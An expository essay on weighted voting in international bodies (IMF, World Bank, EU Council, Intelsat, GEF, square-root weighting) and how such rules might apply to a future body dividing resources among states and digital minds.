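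Most IMF members don't cast their own votes in day-to-day business. The IMF's Executive Board has 25 directors, and a few large members each have their own. The rest form groups, some with more than 20 countries, and each group's director must cast all its votes the same way. This adds a third tier to two-tier voting, since a government can lose the argument within its group. An allocation body could use the IMF's weights without adopting its board structure.

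### The veto at 85%

Most IMF decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast, but a change to quotas needs 85% of all votes. The United States can block any such change because the other 190 members together have only 83.5%. No other member can do this alone. China, Japan and India have more than a third of the world's people, and together they hold 14.85% of the votes, just short of the share needed to block a change. The euro area countries have enough votes to block one if they vote together.

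Colodenco and colleagues calculated what would happen if the IMF redistributed all quotas strictly by its formula. The United States would fall to 13.99% of the votes and lose its veto, while China would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. They consider both results politically unfeasible at present and quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista's remark that "veto power is used to protect veto power". Votes would match economic size more closely, but the IMF would be no fairer to the poor. Some of the poorest countries would also lose voting share because their economies have grown slowly.

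Actual shares differ from calculated ones because the formula normally guides only new quotas. Suppose the members increase total quotas by a fraction *g* and distribute the whole increase by the formula. A member with an actual share *a* and a calculated share *c* then ends up with

(*a* + *g* × *c*) / (1 + *g*).

An increase of 50% would move each member one third of the way from its actual share to its calculated share. China would then have about 8.7% of the votes, and the United States would have about 15.7% and keep its veto.

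The members have rarely gone even that far. In the review they agreed in 2010, they distributed 60% of the increase by the formula and 40% by special arrangements, based mostly on GDP. In the latest review, the sixteenth, they raised every quota by the same 50%. This left *a* unchanged for every member, and G20 Brazil notes that it was the IMF's first increase without any change in shares.

### Reviews that change nothing

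The 2010 agreement took until January 2016 to come into force. The IMF (2020) announced that the fifteenth review had ended in February 2020 with no increase. For the sixteenth, the IMF (2023) proposed the uniform 50% increase, and the governors approved it that December. It still has no legal effect because members holding 85% of quotas must first consent. That again requires the United States, whose government needs the approval of Congress. The IMF published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) in May, and the October meetings in Bangkok did not settle the matter. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on October 14 that the United States was still working to secure that approval.

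The seventeenth review was meant to deal with the shares themselves. The governors had asked for possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reported that the deadline had moved to spring 2026 and that the task had narrowed to a "set of principles to guide future discussions".

The result was the eight Diriyah principles of April 2026. The fifth covers votes in the most detail. It calls for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protection for the poorest members, and no excessive change for any member in a single review, but it includes no numbers or dates. The International Monetary and Financial Committee, whose ministers set the IMF's direction, failed to agree on a joint statement that month. The Bretton Woods Project (2026) counts this as the eighth such failure.

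In October, the committee urged members to finish approving the sixteenth review and to pursue the seventeenth under the Diriyah principles, according to the Chinese central bank's account in TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for early agreement on a new formula and a clear timetable. Bessent also wants a new formula and shares that follow members' position in the world economy. But he said the IMF has enough resources and future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. Shares usually change when quotas increase, so if members decide in a review that the IMF doesn't need more money, they would also lose the usual opportunity to correct the shares.

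The World Bank's formula is simpler. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) gives it as 80% GDP blend and 20% contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for poor countries, with compression to reduce the spread. Before compression, a country with 5% of the GDP blend would score 4.2% if it made 1% of IDA contributions and 6% if it made 10%. Giving more to poor countries thus earns a donor more votes over them, but only through the formula, which is again just a guide.

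The Bank's latest review measured all 189 IBRD members against this formula and found 45 under-represented and 144 over-represented. These terms compare a country's voting power with the formula's result, not with its population. The formula favours larger economies, as the Development Committee acknowledges, so a poor country can count as over-represented while having much less voting weight per person than the United States.

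Executive directors considered 17 simulated reforms, but neither of the main remedies had enough support. Issuing new shares to under-represented members would have needed 75% of the votes, and the 45 under-represented countries held 47.5% of the shares. If votes matched shares and all 45 countries were in favour, they would still have needed more than half of the over-represented members' votes, and those members would have been voting to reduce their own influence.

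Increasing basic votes would have required 85% of the total vote, which gives the United States a veto here too. In one simulation, raising basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of the total increased the 25 low-income countries' share of the votes from 2% to about 2.3%. The two remedies also work against each other, because new shares allocated by the formula help large economies and basic votes help small ones.

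The directors did agree on other ways to strengthen the voice of borrowing countries, such as training for board officials, five more places in a secondment programme and a working group on low-income countries. The Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025) records that the previous review also ended without any change in votes. The Bank did adjust its shares in 2010 and 2018, but both realignments involved new shares, and some members have since had trouble paying for theirs.

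An allocation body's voting weights would be at least as hard to correct, because they would determine who received land and energy. A member asked to give up votes would know that it could receive less of both.

### Whether those who pay should decide

The usual defence of these weights is that states should control money in proportion to what they put in. The IMF and the World Bank hold their members' money and can lose it. If borrowers could outvote lenders, they could approve cheap loans to themselves, and the lenders would then pay in less or leave. The World Bank's shareholding principles likewise state that shareholding brings "both rights and responsibilities".

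A related argument is that giving large contributors more votes protects the World Bank's credit. The Bank raises money by selling bonds, and its AAA rating lets it borrow cheaply. Investors rely on the rich shareholders who back those bonds, and those shareholders would be less willing to back them without control over the lending. Even a poor country that wants more votes benefits when the Bank can lend at low interest.

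The argument about credit has little bearing on a body that only divides resources, because such a body sells no bonds and has no credit rating to protect. If it later wanted to borrow to build something, it could set up a separate bank with its own voting rule.

The argument about payment applies to only some of the resources. No state has paid for distant galaxies, so no state has a contributor's claim to more votes on how to divide them. Land and energy can support such a claim because some country must give them up, but that contribution depends more on geography than on GDP. A poor desert state that provided land and sunlight for data centres might contribute more than a rich, crowded one, and a rule based on actual contribution would then give it more votes despite its smaller GDP.

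The argument for weighting votes by contribution is strongest for the body's own budget, which would pay for inspectors and offices. A state that finances a quarter of the inspectors has a fair claim to a large say over how many there are. The Treaty of Rome's separate voting scale for the Social Fund is one model. Colodenco and colleagues similarly suggest that IMF members might consider separating votes on governance from the other functions of quotas.

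The IMF used economic weight to divide a new resource in August 2021, when it created SDRs worth $650 billion to help its members through the pandemic. No member had to pay for them, and the Articles of Agreement required the IMF to distribute them in proportion to quotas. The United States received about $113 billion, or $340 per inhabitant, while India received about $18 billion, or $13 per inhabitant, a roughly 26-fold difference per person. Quotas may be a sensible basis for subscriptions, but this allocation gave the least to many of the countries most in need of reserves, and rich countries later offered to lend some of their SDRs on.

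Defenders of economic weighting also argue that agreements need the support of states that can carry them out. If the countries with most of the world's computing power and energy refused to honour the resource terms, the other countries' votes would achieve little for anyone, including the digital minds. This is a serious reason to secure those countries' consent, but it does not justify giving them votes in proportion to GDP. A treaty could require the consent of states that control a certain share of computing power and give them no extra weight otherwise. That would create a veto with all the dangers of the IMF's, but it would be tied to the ability to carry out the terms rather than to GDP.

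Economic weighting is also somewhat circular. GDP depends partly on the land, energy and machines a country already controls, and the body would be deciding who should control such resources. A GDP formula would therefore give the most votes to the states that had the most to begin with. If those states used their votes to obtain more, their GDP would rise and they would gain still more votes at the next review.

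### Intelsat and shares in a joint project

Contribution-based votes make more sense when the members build something together, as they did in Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. Under its interim agreement of 1964, members invested roughly in line with their expected use of the satellites and voted in proportion to their investment. The United States, acting through the company Comsat, had 61% of the votes.

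Important decisions needed the support of the largest member, Comsat, plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. The United States could therefore block these decisions but not pass them alone, despite its majority. The agreement also limited how far new members could dilute the original shares, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. Investment shares now followed each member's actual use of the satellites and changed regularly, so a country that made more calls paid more and gained votes. Intelsat's voting weights therefore kept up with what they were meant to measure, unlike the IMF's. The agreement also set binding limits on the largest member. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the total vote. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the voting shares from at least four governors, or the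 support of all but three governors regardless of their shares. Each state also had one vote in a separate assembly.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed an international AI project along similar lines in January 2026. Members would vote according to their equity, and the United States would hold 52%. The case for so large a share is mostly practical. American companies lead in AI, so the United States could continue alone and would have little reason to join a project in which other governments could outvote it. Its partners would gain a stake and a voice in a technology that the United States might otherwise develop without them.

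The partners' power would depend more on the decision threshold than on a few extra points of equity. Under a simple majority, the United States could decide every vote alone, so the partners who owned the other 48% of the project would have no power. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would still have a veto but would need the support of partners with about 15% of the votes to pass a decision.

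An allocation body differs from both projects because it would divide the world's land and energy, and nobody could stay out of that division. Intelsat's members shared the cost of satellites and the income from them, and a country that didn't join could still send telegrams by cable. If votes in an allocation body were based on investment, a person whose government had invested nothing would have no say over resources on which their life might depend.

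An international AI project might create digital minds, own their work and profit from it. If the project or its largest shareholders also set the resource terms, they would have a conflict of interest, because they would be deciding what they owe the minds whose work earns their income.

### Votes from digital labour

GDP weighting raises this conflict of interest even where no such project exists. GDP counts the market value of what a country produces, whoever or whatever does the work. If digital minds write software, design drugs and run factories in a country, their output raises its GDP, and a GDP formula then gives its government more votes.

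Let *h* be a host state's present share of world output. Suppose that digital minds in that state add new output equal to *d* times the present world total, and that nothing else changes. The host's share becomes

(*h* + *d*) / (1 + *d*).

A host that starts with 20% reaches 50% when *d* is 0.6. At a growth rate of 10% a year, the world economy would expand by that 60% in about five years. Under a pure GDP formula with a simple majority, the host could then block any proposal alone, even though the number of people living there had not changed. With slightly more output, it could also pass any proposal alone.

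The IMF formula would slow this down, because GDP counts for only half of it. If the host also had 20% of openness, variability and reserves, and those shares did not change, its total would rise from 20% to 35% before compression. But they probably would change, since exports of digital services and profits paid to foreign owners would raise openness, and surges of investment in data centres would raise variability. Compression would help very little, since it turns a ten-to-one advantage into a nine-to-one advantage.

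A company from one country may run digital minds in data centres in another. Their output then counts towards the GDP of the country with the data centres. The profits add to the national income of the owner's country, but not to its GDP. A formula based on GDP would therefore give more votes to host countries, and governments that wanted votes could compete to attract data centres. A formula based on national income would give more votes to owners' countries, and governments could compete to attract company headquarters.

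Weighting votes by economic size or contribution would not give digital minds themselves a larger say, although the resource terms might decide whether they could own property, receive pay or move to another country. Their output counts in full towards the host country's GDP even if they receive nothing for it. The arrangement resembles a wage tribunal in which an employer gains votes whenever its staff work harder. A host would also have a reason to oppose freedom of movement, because it would lose votes whenever a digital mind left.

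Humans in non-host states would lose influence too, because their states' voting shares would shrink as host states' economies grew, even if they produced as much as before. A non-host state with 5% of the votes under a pure GDP formula would have about 3% once *d* reached 0.6. Such states may depend most on a guaranteed human share, since they would have little income from digital minds to replace what their citizens lost.

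Measured GDP might not rise as fast as this example assumes. If digital minds make software and research very cheap, the total market value of that work could fall even as the amount of it multiplied. A larger share of GDP would then come from things that stayed scarce, such as land, energy and human care. This would weaken the effect on votes and could shift votes towards countries rich in land or minerals. GDP would still be no better a measure of how many people a decision affected.

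The founders could try to exclude digital minds' output from the count. Statisticians would then have to decide how much of a new drug's value came from the digital mind that designed it, the humans who tested it and the laboratory they used. Economists have no agreed way to divide such joint output, and every host would gain from an estimate that credited more of it to its humans.

Another option is to fix the weights permanently, using GDP from a year before digital minds produced much. No host could then gain votes by running more of them. The IMF comes close to this by accident, since its present quotas date from an agreement made in 2010. But fixed weights become outdated. China's share of IMF votes is now less than half of what the formula implies, and members have spent years arguing over the gap. Fixed weights would also favour whichever countries were rich in the chosen year, so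 states would fight over which year to use.

A cap like Intelsat's 40% would be easier to apply because it needs no estimate of who produced what. It would stop any one host from controlling the body alone, although two or three could still control it together. Even if a cap and a fixed base year both worked, votes would follow human economic output from before digital minds arrived. By that measure, the United States has several times India's voting weight with less than a quarter of India's population.

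## Double majorities of states and people

Equal votes give small states far more say than their populations warrant, and economic weights do the same for rich states. A *double majority* is meant to avoid both results by requiring a proposal to meet one threshold for states and another for population. The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU law, has used such a rule since November 2014.

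### The EU Council's rule

The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* sets out the rule for proposals from the European Commission:

- At least 55% of the member states must vote in favour. Since 55% of 27 is 14.85, this means 15 states.
- Those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population.
- States with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal only if there are at least four of them. If three or fewer oppose it, the proposal passes however many people they contain.

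An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 states, while the required share of the population stays at 65%.

The two tests allow very different groups to block a proposal. By the population shares that Kovács and colleagues use, the 13 smallest states have only 9.5% of the EU's people, but together they can block a proposal because it needs the support of 15 states and only 14 others remain. Germany, France and Italy have 47% of the people but cannot block a proposal unless a fourth state, even one as small as Malta, joins them.

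The Council passes about 80% of EU legislation under this rule. The Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* lists subjects on which every state still has a veto. They include foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, new rights for EU citizens, the harmonisation of indirect taxes, and some measures on justice, home affairs and social protection. They also include the EU's revenue, which it calls its "own resources", and its long-term budget.

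EU states let a double majority outvote them on most laws, but they have kept a veto over how much money the Union may raise and over its long-term spending plan. Those two vetoes matter most for an allocation body. The Council's record is therefore good evidence that states will accept a double majority for making rules, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one for dividing resources.

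### Why the middle-sized states lose

Before 2014 each state had a fixed number of votes. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, set the numbers for a Union of 25. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy had 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27, and Malta 3. A proposal needed 232 of the 321 votes and the support of a majority of the states, representing 62% of the population. The draft constitution of 2003 dropped the fixed votes and required only a majority of the states (13 of 25) representing 60% of the population.

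According to Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, Germany was a leading advocate of the change and defended it by appealing to the equality of both states and citizens. The constitution failed, but the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 adopted the same design with higher thresholds. Reluctant governments won a delay until 2014.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated each member's Banzhaf index under the Nice treaty and the draft constitution. The last two columns give Kovács and colleagues' figures for the present rule with 27 members.

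| Member | Nice treaty, 25 members | Draft constitution, 25 members | Present rule, 27 members | Present share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.56% | 13.36% | 12.21% | 18.81% |
| France | 8.56% | 9.49% | 10.08% | 15.18% |
| Spain | 8.12% | 6.96% | 7.69% | 10.72% |
| Poland | 8.12% | 6.74% | 6.21% | 8.20% |
| Netherlands | 4.23% | 3.65% | 3.79% | 3.97% |
| Czech Republic | 3.91% | 2.85% | 2.97% | 2.41% |
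| Latvia | 1.33% | 1.87% | 1.90% | 0.42% |
| Malta | 1.00% | 1.64% | 1.74% | 0.12% |

Compared with the Nice treaty, the draft constitution gave more power to the four largest members and the six smallest. Every member in between, from Spain down to Lithuania, lost some.

The reason is that the test of states gives every member about the same amount of power, while the test of population gives each an amount roughly in proportion to its people. Added together, these make a straight line. If *p* is a state's percentage of the EU's population, its Banzhaf index under the present rule is close to

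β = 1.67 + 0.56 *p*,

also in per cent, and this line fits all 27 members to within 0.3 percentage points. Malta owes nearly all of its power to the constant, and Germany owes most of its power to its population. A middle-sized state gets only a moderate amount from each.

Under the Treaty of Nice, votes rose quickly from small states to middle-sized ones and then flattened, so Spain had 27 votes to Germany's 29, though it had half as many people. Replacing such a curve with a straight line shifts power from middle-sized states to the smallest and largest. Lionel Penrose warned in 1952 that a pair of votes, one by population and one by country, would tend to favour large countries.

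Blocs of states had even more at stake than single members. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg, voting together, would have had 14.9% of the power under the Nice treaty and 31.2% under the draft constitution. They suggest this is why those four governments fought so hard for the new rule.

### How often a measure can pass

If every coalition is equally likely, 22.5% of coalitions could have passed a measure under the draft constitution, but only 3.6% under the Nice treaty. The share under the present rule is about 13%, calculated from Kovács and colleagues' population shares. About 35% of coalitions meet the present rule's requirement on the number of states, but the population requirement rules out more than half of those.

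The studies that Ehin reviews found no deadlock in the Council after ten countries joined in 2004, although many people had feared it and a passage rate of 3.6% suggests that hardly anything could pass. Voting patterns changed little, and the Council agreed as large a share of its acts by consensus as before. Ministers bargain before a decision rather than voting at random, and they settle most matters without a formal vote. The passage rate is therefore useful for comparing voting rules, but it predicts poorly how much a body will get done.

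The rule still shapes the bargaining, because all the negotiators can work out who could block a decision. Ehin gives two examples of a large state upsetting a deal at the last minute. In 2023 Germany held up the plan to phase out combustion engines, and in 2024 it unexpectedly abstained on a law about companies' duties of care in their supply chains. An allocation body could not count on the EU's habit of consensus, which developed over decades among neighbours who meet many times a year and will need each other's votes again.

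### When states join or leave

When membership changes under a double majority, the number of states, the total population and the number of votes needed all change at once, sometimes with surprising results.

Kovács and colleagues calculated how voting power would change if the six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, and then if Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia followed. They used recent population data and left out the rule about four blocking members, which affects almost no coalitions. The six Balkan countries would add only 3.9% to the EU's population but raise the number of states a proposal needs from 15 to 19. Small members get their power from the test of states, so the smallest present members would gain power when the six joined. Malta has 1.74% of the power today, and Montenegro, which is about as populous, would have 1.80% in a Union of 33. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso, who showed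 Luxembourg's lack of power before 1973, named this effect the paradox of new members.

The paradox disappears in the larger enlargement. With 36 members, a proposal would need the support of 20 states, only one more than with 33, while the population would be 14.5% larger than it is now. Every present member would lose power, and Ukraine would rank fifth, with 5.4% of the power.

Large states would lose voting power in both cases. If France and Germany always voted together, their joint Banzhaf index would fall from 18.4% today to 14.0% with 33 members, then recover slightly to 14.6% with 36. Their joint Shapley–Shubik index is much higher, at 41%, and would fall at both steps. Ehin found that two groups, the six founding members and the large states, could still block a decision in every scenario. A group can therefore keep its veto even if its power index falls.

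Small states can have a lot of voting power if they act as a bloc. Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states together have 6.3% of the EU's people. Kovács and colleagues find that if these six states voted as one, they would have a Banzhaf index of 15.0%, the highest in the Council and ahead of Germany's. On the Shapley–Shubik index they would rank only fourth.

Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018) showed in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* that the United Kingdom's departure, which took place in 2020, would reduce the power of the eight smallest remaining members, even though every remaining state would have a larger share of both the states and the population. This happens because the number of states required is rounded up. With 28 members, 55% comes to 15.4, so a proposal needed 16 states. With 27 it needs 15. To confirm this explanation, Kirsch and colleagues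 repeated the calculation with the number held at 16.

| Member | With the UK, 16 of 28 | Without the UK, 15 of 27 | Without the UK, if still 16 of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.19% | 11.89% | 9.92% |
| Poland | 5.07% | 6.54% | 5.66% |
| Ireland | 2.22% | 2.22% | 2.60% |
| Malta | 1.79% | 1.71% | 2.23% |

A difference of one state in the threshold determined whether Malta lost 4% of its power or gained 24%. Under a single scale based on the square root of population, every remaining state would have gained about 9%.

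Poland's voting power rose most, by 29%, while that of Romania, the next largest country, rose only 6%. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this difference to how the EU's population is distributed among its members. Before Britain left, six large states held 70% of the population and the next largest state was much smaller, so losing one large state changed which combinations the others could form.

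The rounding would matter far less in a body of 193 states. A 55% test would require 107 states, and one state more or less makes a smaller difference there than it does with a threshold of 15. The gap between large and small states would matter more, because two states have far more people than any other.

### The same tests applied to the world

On a 65% population test, states with more than 35% of the world's people could block any proposal. India has 1.48 billion people and China 1.41 billion, which together make 34.8% of the world's 8.30 billion, just short of a veto. If the body counted only the people of its member states, Taiwan and other non-members would drop out of the total, and the two countries' share would rise to almost exactly 35%. The choice of total could therefore decide whether the two countries hold a joint veto. Under the EU's rule that a blocking group must include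 at least four members, they would need two partners whichever total was used, and almost any two would be enough.

India or China could also block a proposal without the other, but only with the support of all of the next six countries by population: the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. If both India and China were in favour, around twenty of the next largest states would have to oppose a proposal to stop it.

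These sums would change if a large state refused to join. Without India, the total population would be smaller, and China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria could block a decision on their own. The founders might well have to set the thresholds before they knew which large states would sign.

The rich democracies would have no such power. The United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 13% of the world's people. The United States and China, which experts expect to host most digital minds at first, have only 21% between them. The likely hosts therefore could not veto terms that the rest of humanity wanted, which would give the United States a strong reason not to join.

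The double majority helps most against vote buying. Under equal votes, a buyer could pass a measure with the governments of 3.4% of humanity. Under the two tests, the buyer would need 107 governments whose states contain at least 65% of humanity. Japan's extra aid to pro-whaling countries came to $18 per inhabitant, and at that rate the yearly cost of buying a majority would rise from about $5 billion to about $97 billion. If each delegate follows a bare majority at home, the smallest share of humanity that could carry a vote rises from 1.7% to 32.5%.

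However, buying enough votes to block a proposal would still be cheap. The 87 smallest states, which contain less than 3.4% of humanity, could defeat any proposal on the test of states, so a buyer who gained from delay would ignore the test of population.

The population test itself is also open to objection. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, points out that a tiny elite decides China's policy, so a vote weighted by China's population would express the will of very few people. The same is true to some degree of any state that casts its votes as a block. The test ensures that the states in a majority contain many people, but not that their governments consulted those people.

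### A test of money in the Global Environment Facility

Several formulas count financial contributions as well as states or people, usually because the contributors would not otherwise take part. The main working example is the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries.

Under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails on a matter of substance, any Council member may demand a formal vote. The proposal then needs the support of 60% of participating states, and the states in favor must together have made 60% of all contributions. The GEF's *Organization* gives the number of participants as 186, so a proposal needs 112 of them. Any 75 participants can block it, as can donors that have given more than 40% of the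 money.

Two details set this rule apart from the IMF's. Most of the Council's 32 members represent a group of countries, but a member may cast each country's vote separately, so a government that disagrees with the rest of its group keeps its vote. The rule also counts all contributions since the GEF began, so a donor that stops paying loses influence only gradually as others give more.

The rule was a compromise between donors and developing countries, which needed each other. The World Bank dominated the GEF during its pilot phase from 1991 to 1994, and developing countries objected. Jakobeit (2004) explains in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* that they were in a strong position because rich countries could not protect forests and the climate without their cooperation. Developing countries wanted the UN's equal votes, donors wanted the World Bank's weighted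 votes, and the GEF combined the two. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) also attributes the reform to developing countries' calls for democratic decisions.

An earlier environmental fund, set up under the Montreal Protocol to help developing countries give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had already tried something similar. Its executive committee had seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. When consensus failed, a decision needed two-thirds of all fourteen and a majority within each group. (Separate majorities of humans and digital minds would follow the same pattern.)

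No one called a formal vote in the GEF's first decade as a reformed body. Jakobeit reads this as a success and argues that the rule still influences decisions, because the chair gauges the sense of the meeting by estimating how a vote would go. That seems plausible, though the voting procedure was also cumbersome enough to discourage anyone from using it. The rule also did not give developing countries an equal say in everything. Donors still decided how much to give, and some Council members from poor countries lacked the staff to prepare for meetings.

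The rule stops those who provide the money and those who must carry out the work from imposing a scheme on each other. The same bargain would suit an allocation body in which two groups of states each controlled something the other needed, such as computing power on one side and land or minerals on the other. But the GEF does not require a majority by population, so the 112 smallest participants and a few large donors could pass a measure against the wishes of India, China and most of humanity.

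### The Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, a journalist who had reported on the UN for twenty years, proposed using all three measures at once. Under his "Binding Triad", a General Assembly resolution would become binding if it had support from enough states, enough of the world's people, and enough of those who pay the UN's budget. Silva (1990), in *Binding Triad, Anyone?*, gives the threshold for states as two-thirds of the Assembly. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes three simple majorities, and argues that a resolution with that much support would be legitimate enough to have the force of law.

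Others have proposed parts of the same idea. World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017) published a plan for binding resolutions when the Security Council cannot or will not act. These resolutions would need the support of two-thirds of the states voting and, as a provisional figure, half of the world's population. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) would require the support of states that pay two-thirds of the budget, but only for decisions with budgetary or economic significance.

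The third test would protect the large payers, which the other two do not protect. For 2025 to 2027 the UN has assessed the United States at 22% of its regular budget and China at 20%. Together they could block any measure that needed the backing of states paying two-thirds of contributions. They would fall slightly short of blocking one that needed only a simple majority, but could block it with Japan and Germany.

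Each added test lets another group block a proposal. A triad would let small states block by their number, populous states by their population and rich states by their payments. This is a good defence against terms that sacrifice one part of humanity to another, but a poor arrangement for a body that must act before someone else takes the resources. If the money test used GDP, a host state whose digital minds raised its share of world output to half could also block every proposal alone.

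### Schwartzberg's average

Schwartzberg, a geographer who spent decades on UN reform, combined the same three measures in a different way. Each state would have a single weighted vote,

WV = (P + C + M) / 3,

where P is its percentage of the population of all UN members, C is its percentage of the contributions they have paid to the UN budget, and M is its equal share of the membership, which is 0.52%. With the data of the time, the United States would have had (4.67 + 22.00 + 0.52) / 3 = 9.1% of the votes. China would have had 7.7%, Japan 7.3%, India 6.0% and the smallest states 0.17% each. In exchange, the Assembly would gain the right to make binding decisions in certain fields.

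Only 33 states would have gained votes, but they contained 79% of the world's people and paid 92% of the budget. The other 158 states' share of the votes would have fallen from 83% to 38%. Schwartzberg argued that they should accept this because a smaller share in an Assembly with real powers was worth more to them than a large share in one without any. That argument holds only if the small states want such an Assembly, since any that feared its decisions would do better to keep it weak.

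An average is easier to satisfy than three separate tests. Suppose a proposal has the support of states with 90% of contributions and 50% of the people, but only 30% of the states. The average is 56.7%, enough for a simple majority, although the proposal fails the test of states. The reverse cannot happen, since any proposal that wins more than half on all three measures also has an average above half. Schwartzberg's formula thus makes decisions easier than the triad does, but it gives each group less protection because a coalition can offset low support on one measure with high support on another.

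Buying the votes of small states would achieve much less than it would under equal voting. The 97 smallest UN members would together have 18% of the votes from their number and population, and their contributions would add only a little. They could no longer pass anything without other states, and under a simple majority they could not block anything alone either.

The weights would have shifted a great deal since 2004. With China's assessment at 20%, up from 1.5%, the formula would now give China 12.5% of the votes if it paid in full, the United States 8.9% and India 6.5%. The formula adjusts to such changes without renegotiation, as Schwartzberg wanted, but the United States would probably not see that as an advantage.

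The same flexibility is a weakness where digital minds are concerned. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) propose a similar three-part formula that uses the size of each member's economy in place of its contributions. If digital labour raised a host's share of world GDP from 20% to 50%, its share of the votes would rise by 10 percentage points, because the formula averages the three parts. Under a pure GDP formula, it would rise by 30 points.

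## Square-root weighting and the conditions it needs

*Square-root weighting*, Lionel Penrose's proposal to give each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population, comes from a theorem, whereas the thresholds of a double majority and the three equal parts of Schwartzberg's average come from bargaining. Like many people in 1946, Penrose hoped the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government, as Machover (2007) recalls in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to an allocation body only if people, governments and the questions before them fit Penrose's assumptions.

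### Penrose's calculation

A citizen can decide a world vote only if the citizen's vote decides the national result and the national delegate's votes then decide the result in the body. If these events are independent, the citizen's chance of deciding the outcome is the product of the two probabilities.

Suppose a country has *N* voters, an odd number, and each votes yes or no as if tossing a fair coin. One voter decides the result only when the others split evenly. Call the number of others 2*j*. They can vote in 2²ʲ different ways, of which (2*j*)!/(*j*!)² are even splits, so the chance is

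P = (2*j*)! / [(*j*!)² × 2²ʲ].

With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways and 6 of these are even splits, which gives 37.5%. For millions of voters the factorials are too large to handle directly, but Stirling's formula gives a close approximation: *n*! ≈ √(2π*n*) × (*n*/e)ⁿ. Once it replaces the factorials, nearly everything cancels, leaving

P ≈ 1/√(π*j*) ≈ √(2/(π*N*)).

In a country of one million voters, each voter's chance of being decisive is 1 in 1,253. In a country of four million, it is 1 in 2,507, or about half. To give citizens of both countries equal influence on the world vote, the larger country's delegate must therefore be decisive twice as often as the smaller one's. If the delegate were decisive four times as often, citizens of the larger country would have twice the influence of citizens of the smaller one.

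If every inhabitant votes, and does so at random, the chance that one person's vote decides a national ballot is about 1 in 48,000 in India and 1 in 121 in Tuvalu. If both countries' delegates had equal power, a Tuvaluan would therefore have 397 times as much influence as an Indian. If the delegates' power were proportional to population, the ratio would be reversed. Making their power proportional to the square root of population gives the two citizens equal influence.

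A different argument leads to the same rule. A delegate who casts all of a country's votes for the national majority overrides the minority, so in effect speaks only for the margin between them. If each of *N* citizens votes by coin toss, the average margin is √(2*N*/π), which is about 800 people in a country of one million and 1,600 in a country of four million. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, cite a related result by the philosopher Peter Morriss that square-root weights with a 50% threshold minimize the average number of citizens whose wishes the body overrules.

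They illustrate the point with an imaginary union of 100 million people. One state has 49 million, three have 16 million each and three have 1 million each. A proposal is supported by 25 million people in the largest state, two-thirds of the people in each of the smallest states and a quarter in each of the middle-sized states, which is 39% of the union. If votes are proportional to population, the largest and smallest states pass it by 52 to 48. With square-root weights of 7, 4 and 1, those states have 10 of the 22 votes and the proposal fails.

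The square-root rule works well when large states are narrowly divided, but it can give a worse answer than population weights when they are united. Suppose everyone in the largest state favours the proposal, along with 7 million people in each middle state, two-thirds of the people in two of the smallest states and one-third in the last. Almost 72% of the union is in favour. Population weights pass the proposal by 51 to 49, but square-root weights defeat it by 13 to 9.

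### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Penrose's theorem concerns voting power, which is harder to write into a treaty than voting weight. In 2004 Życzkowski and Słomczyński, both of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, found a simple way to make a state's voting power match its voting weight. Their plan for the EU of 25 members, known as the *Jagiellonian Compromise*, gave each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population and required 62% of the total weight to pass a proposal. The table gives their figures for five members.

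| Member | Share of EU population | Voting weight | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.19% | 10.37% | 10.36% |
| Poland | 8.42% | 7.05% | 7.06% |
| Netherlands | 3.57% | 4.59% | 4.59% |
| Latvia | 0.51% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Malta | 0.09% | 0.72% | 0.72% |

The close match depends on the threshold. A state is decisive when the other states' yes-votes fall short of the threshold by no more than its own weight. Its power is therefore the chance that their total lands in a window just below the threshold, and the window is as wide as the state's weight. When all coalitions are equally likely, the possible totals form roughly a bell curve centred on 50%. For power to match weight, a window twice as wide must catch twice as much of the curve, which happens where the curve is nearly straight. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre. This gives the formula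 for the best threshold,

q = ½ × (1 + √(ΣN) / Σ√N),

where ΣN is the total population and Σ√N is the sum of the square roots of the states' populations.

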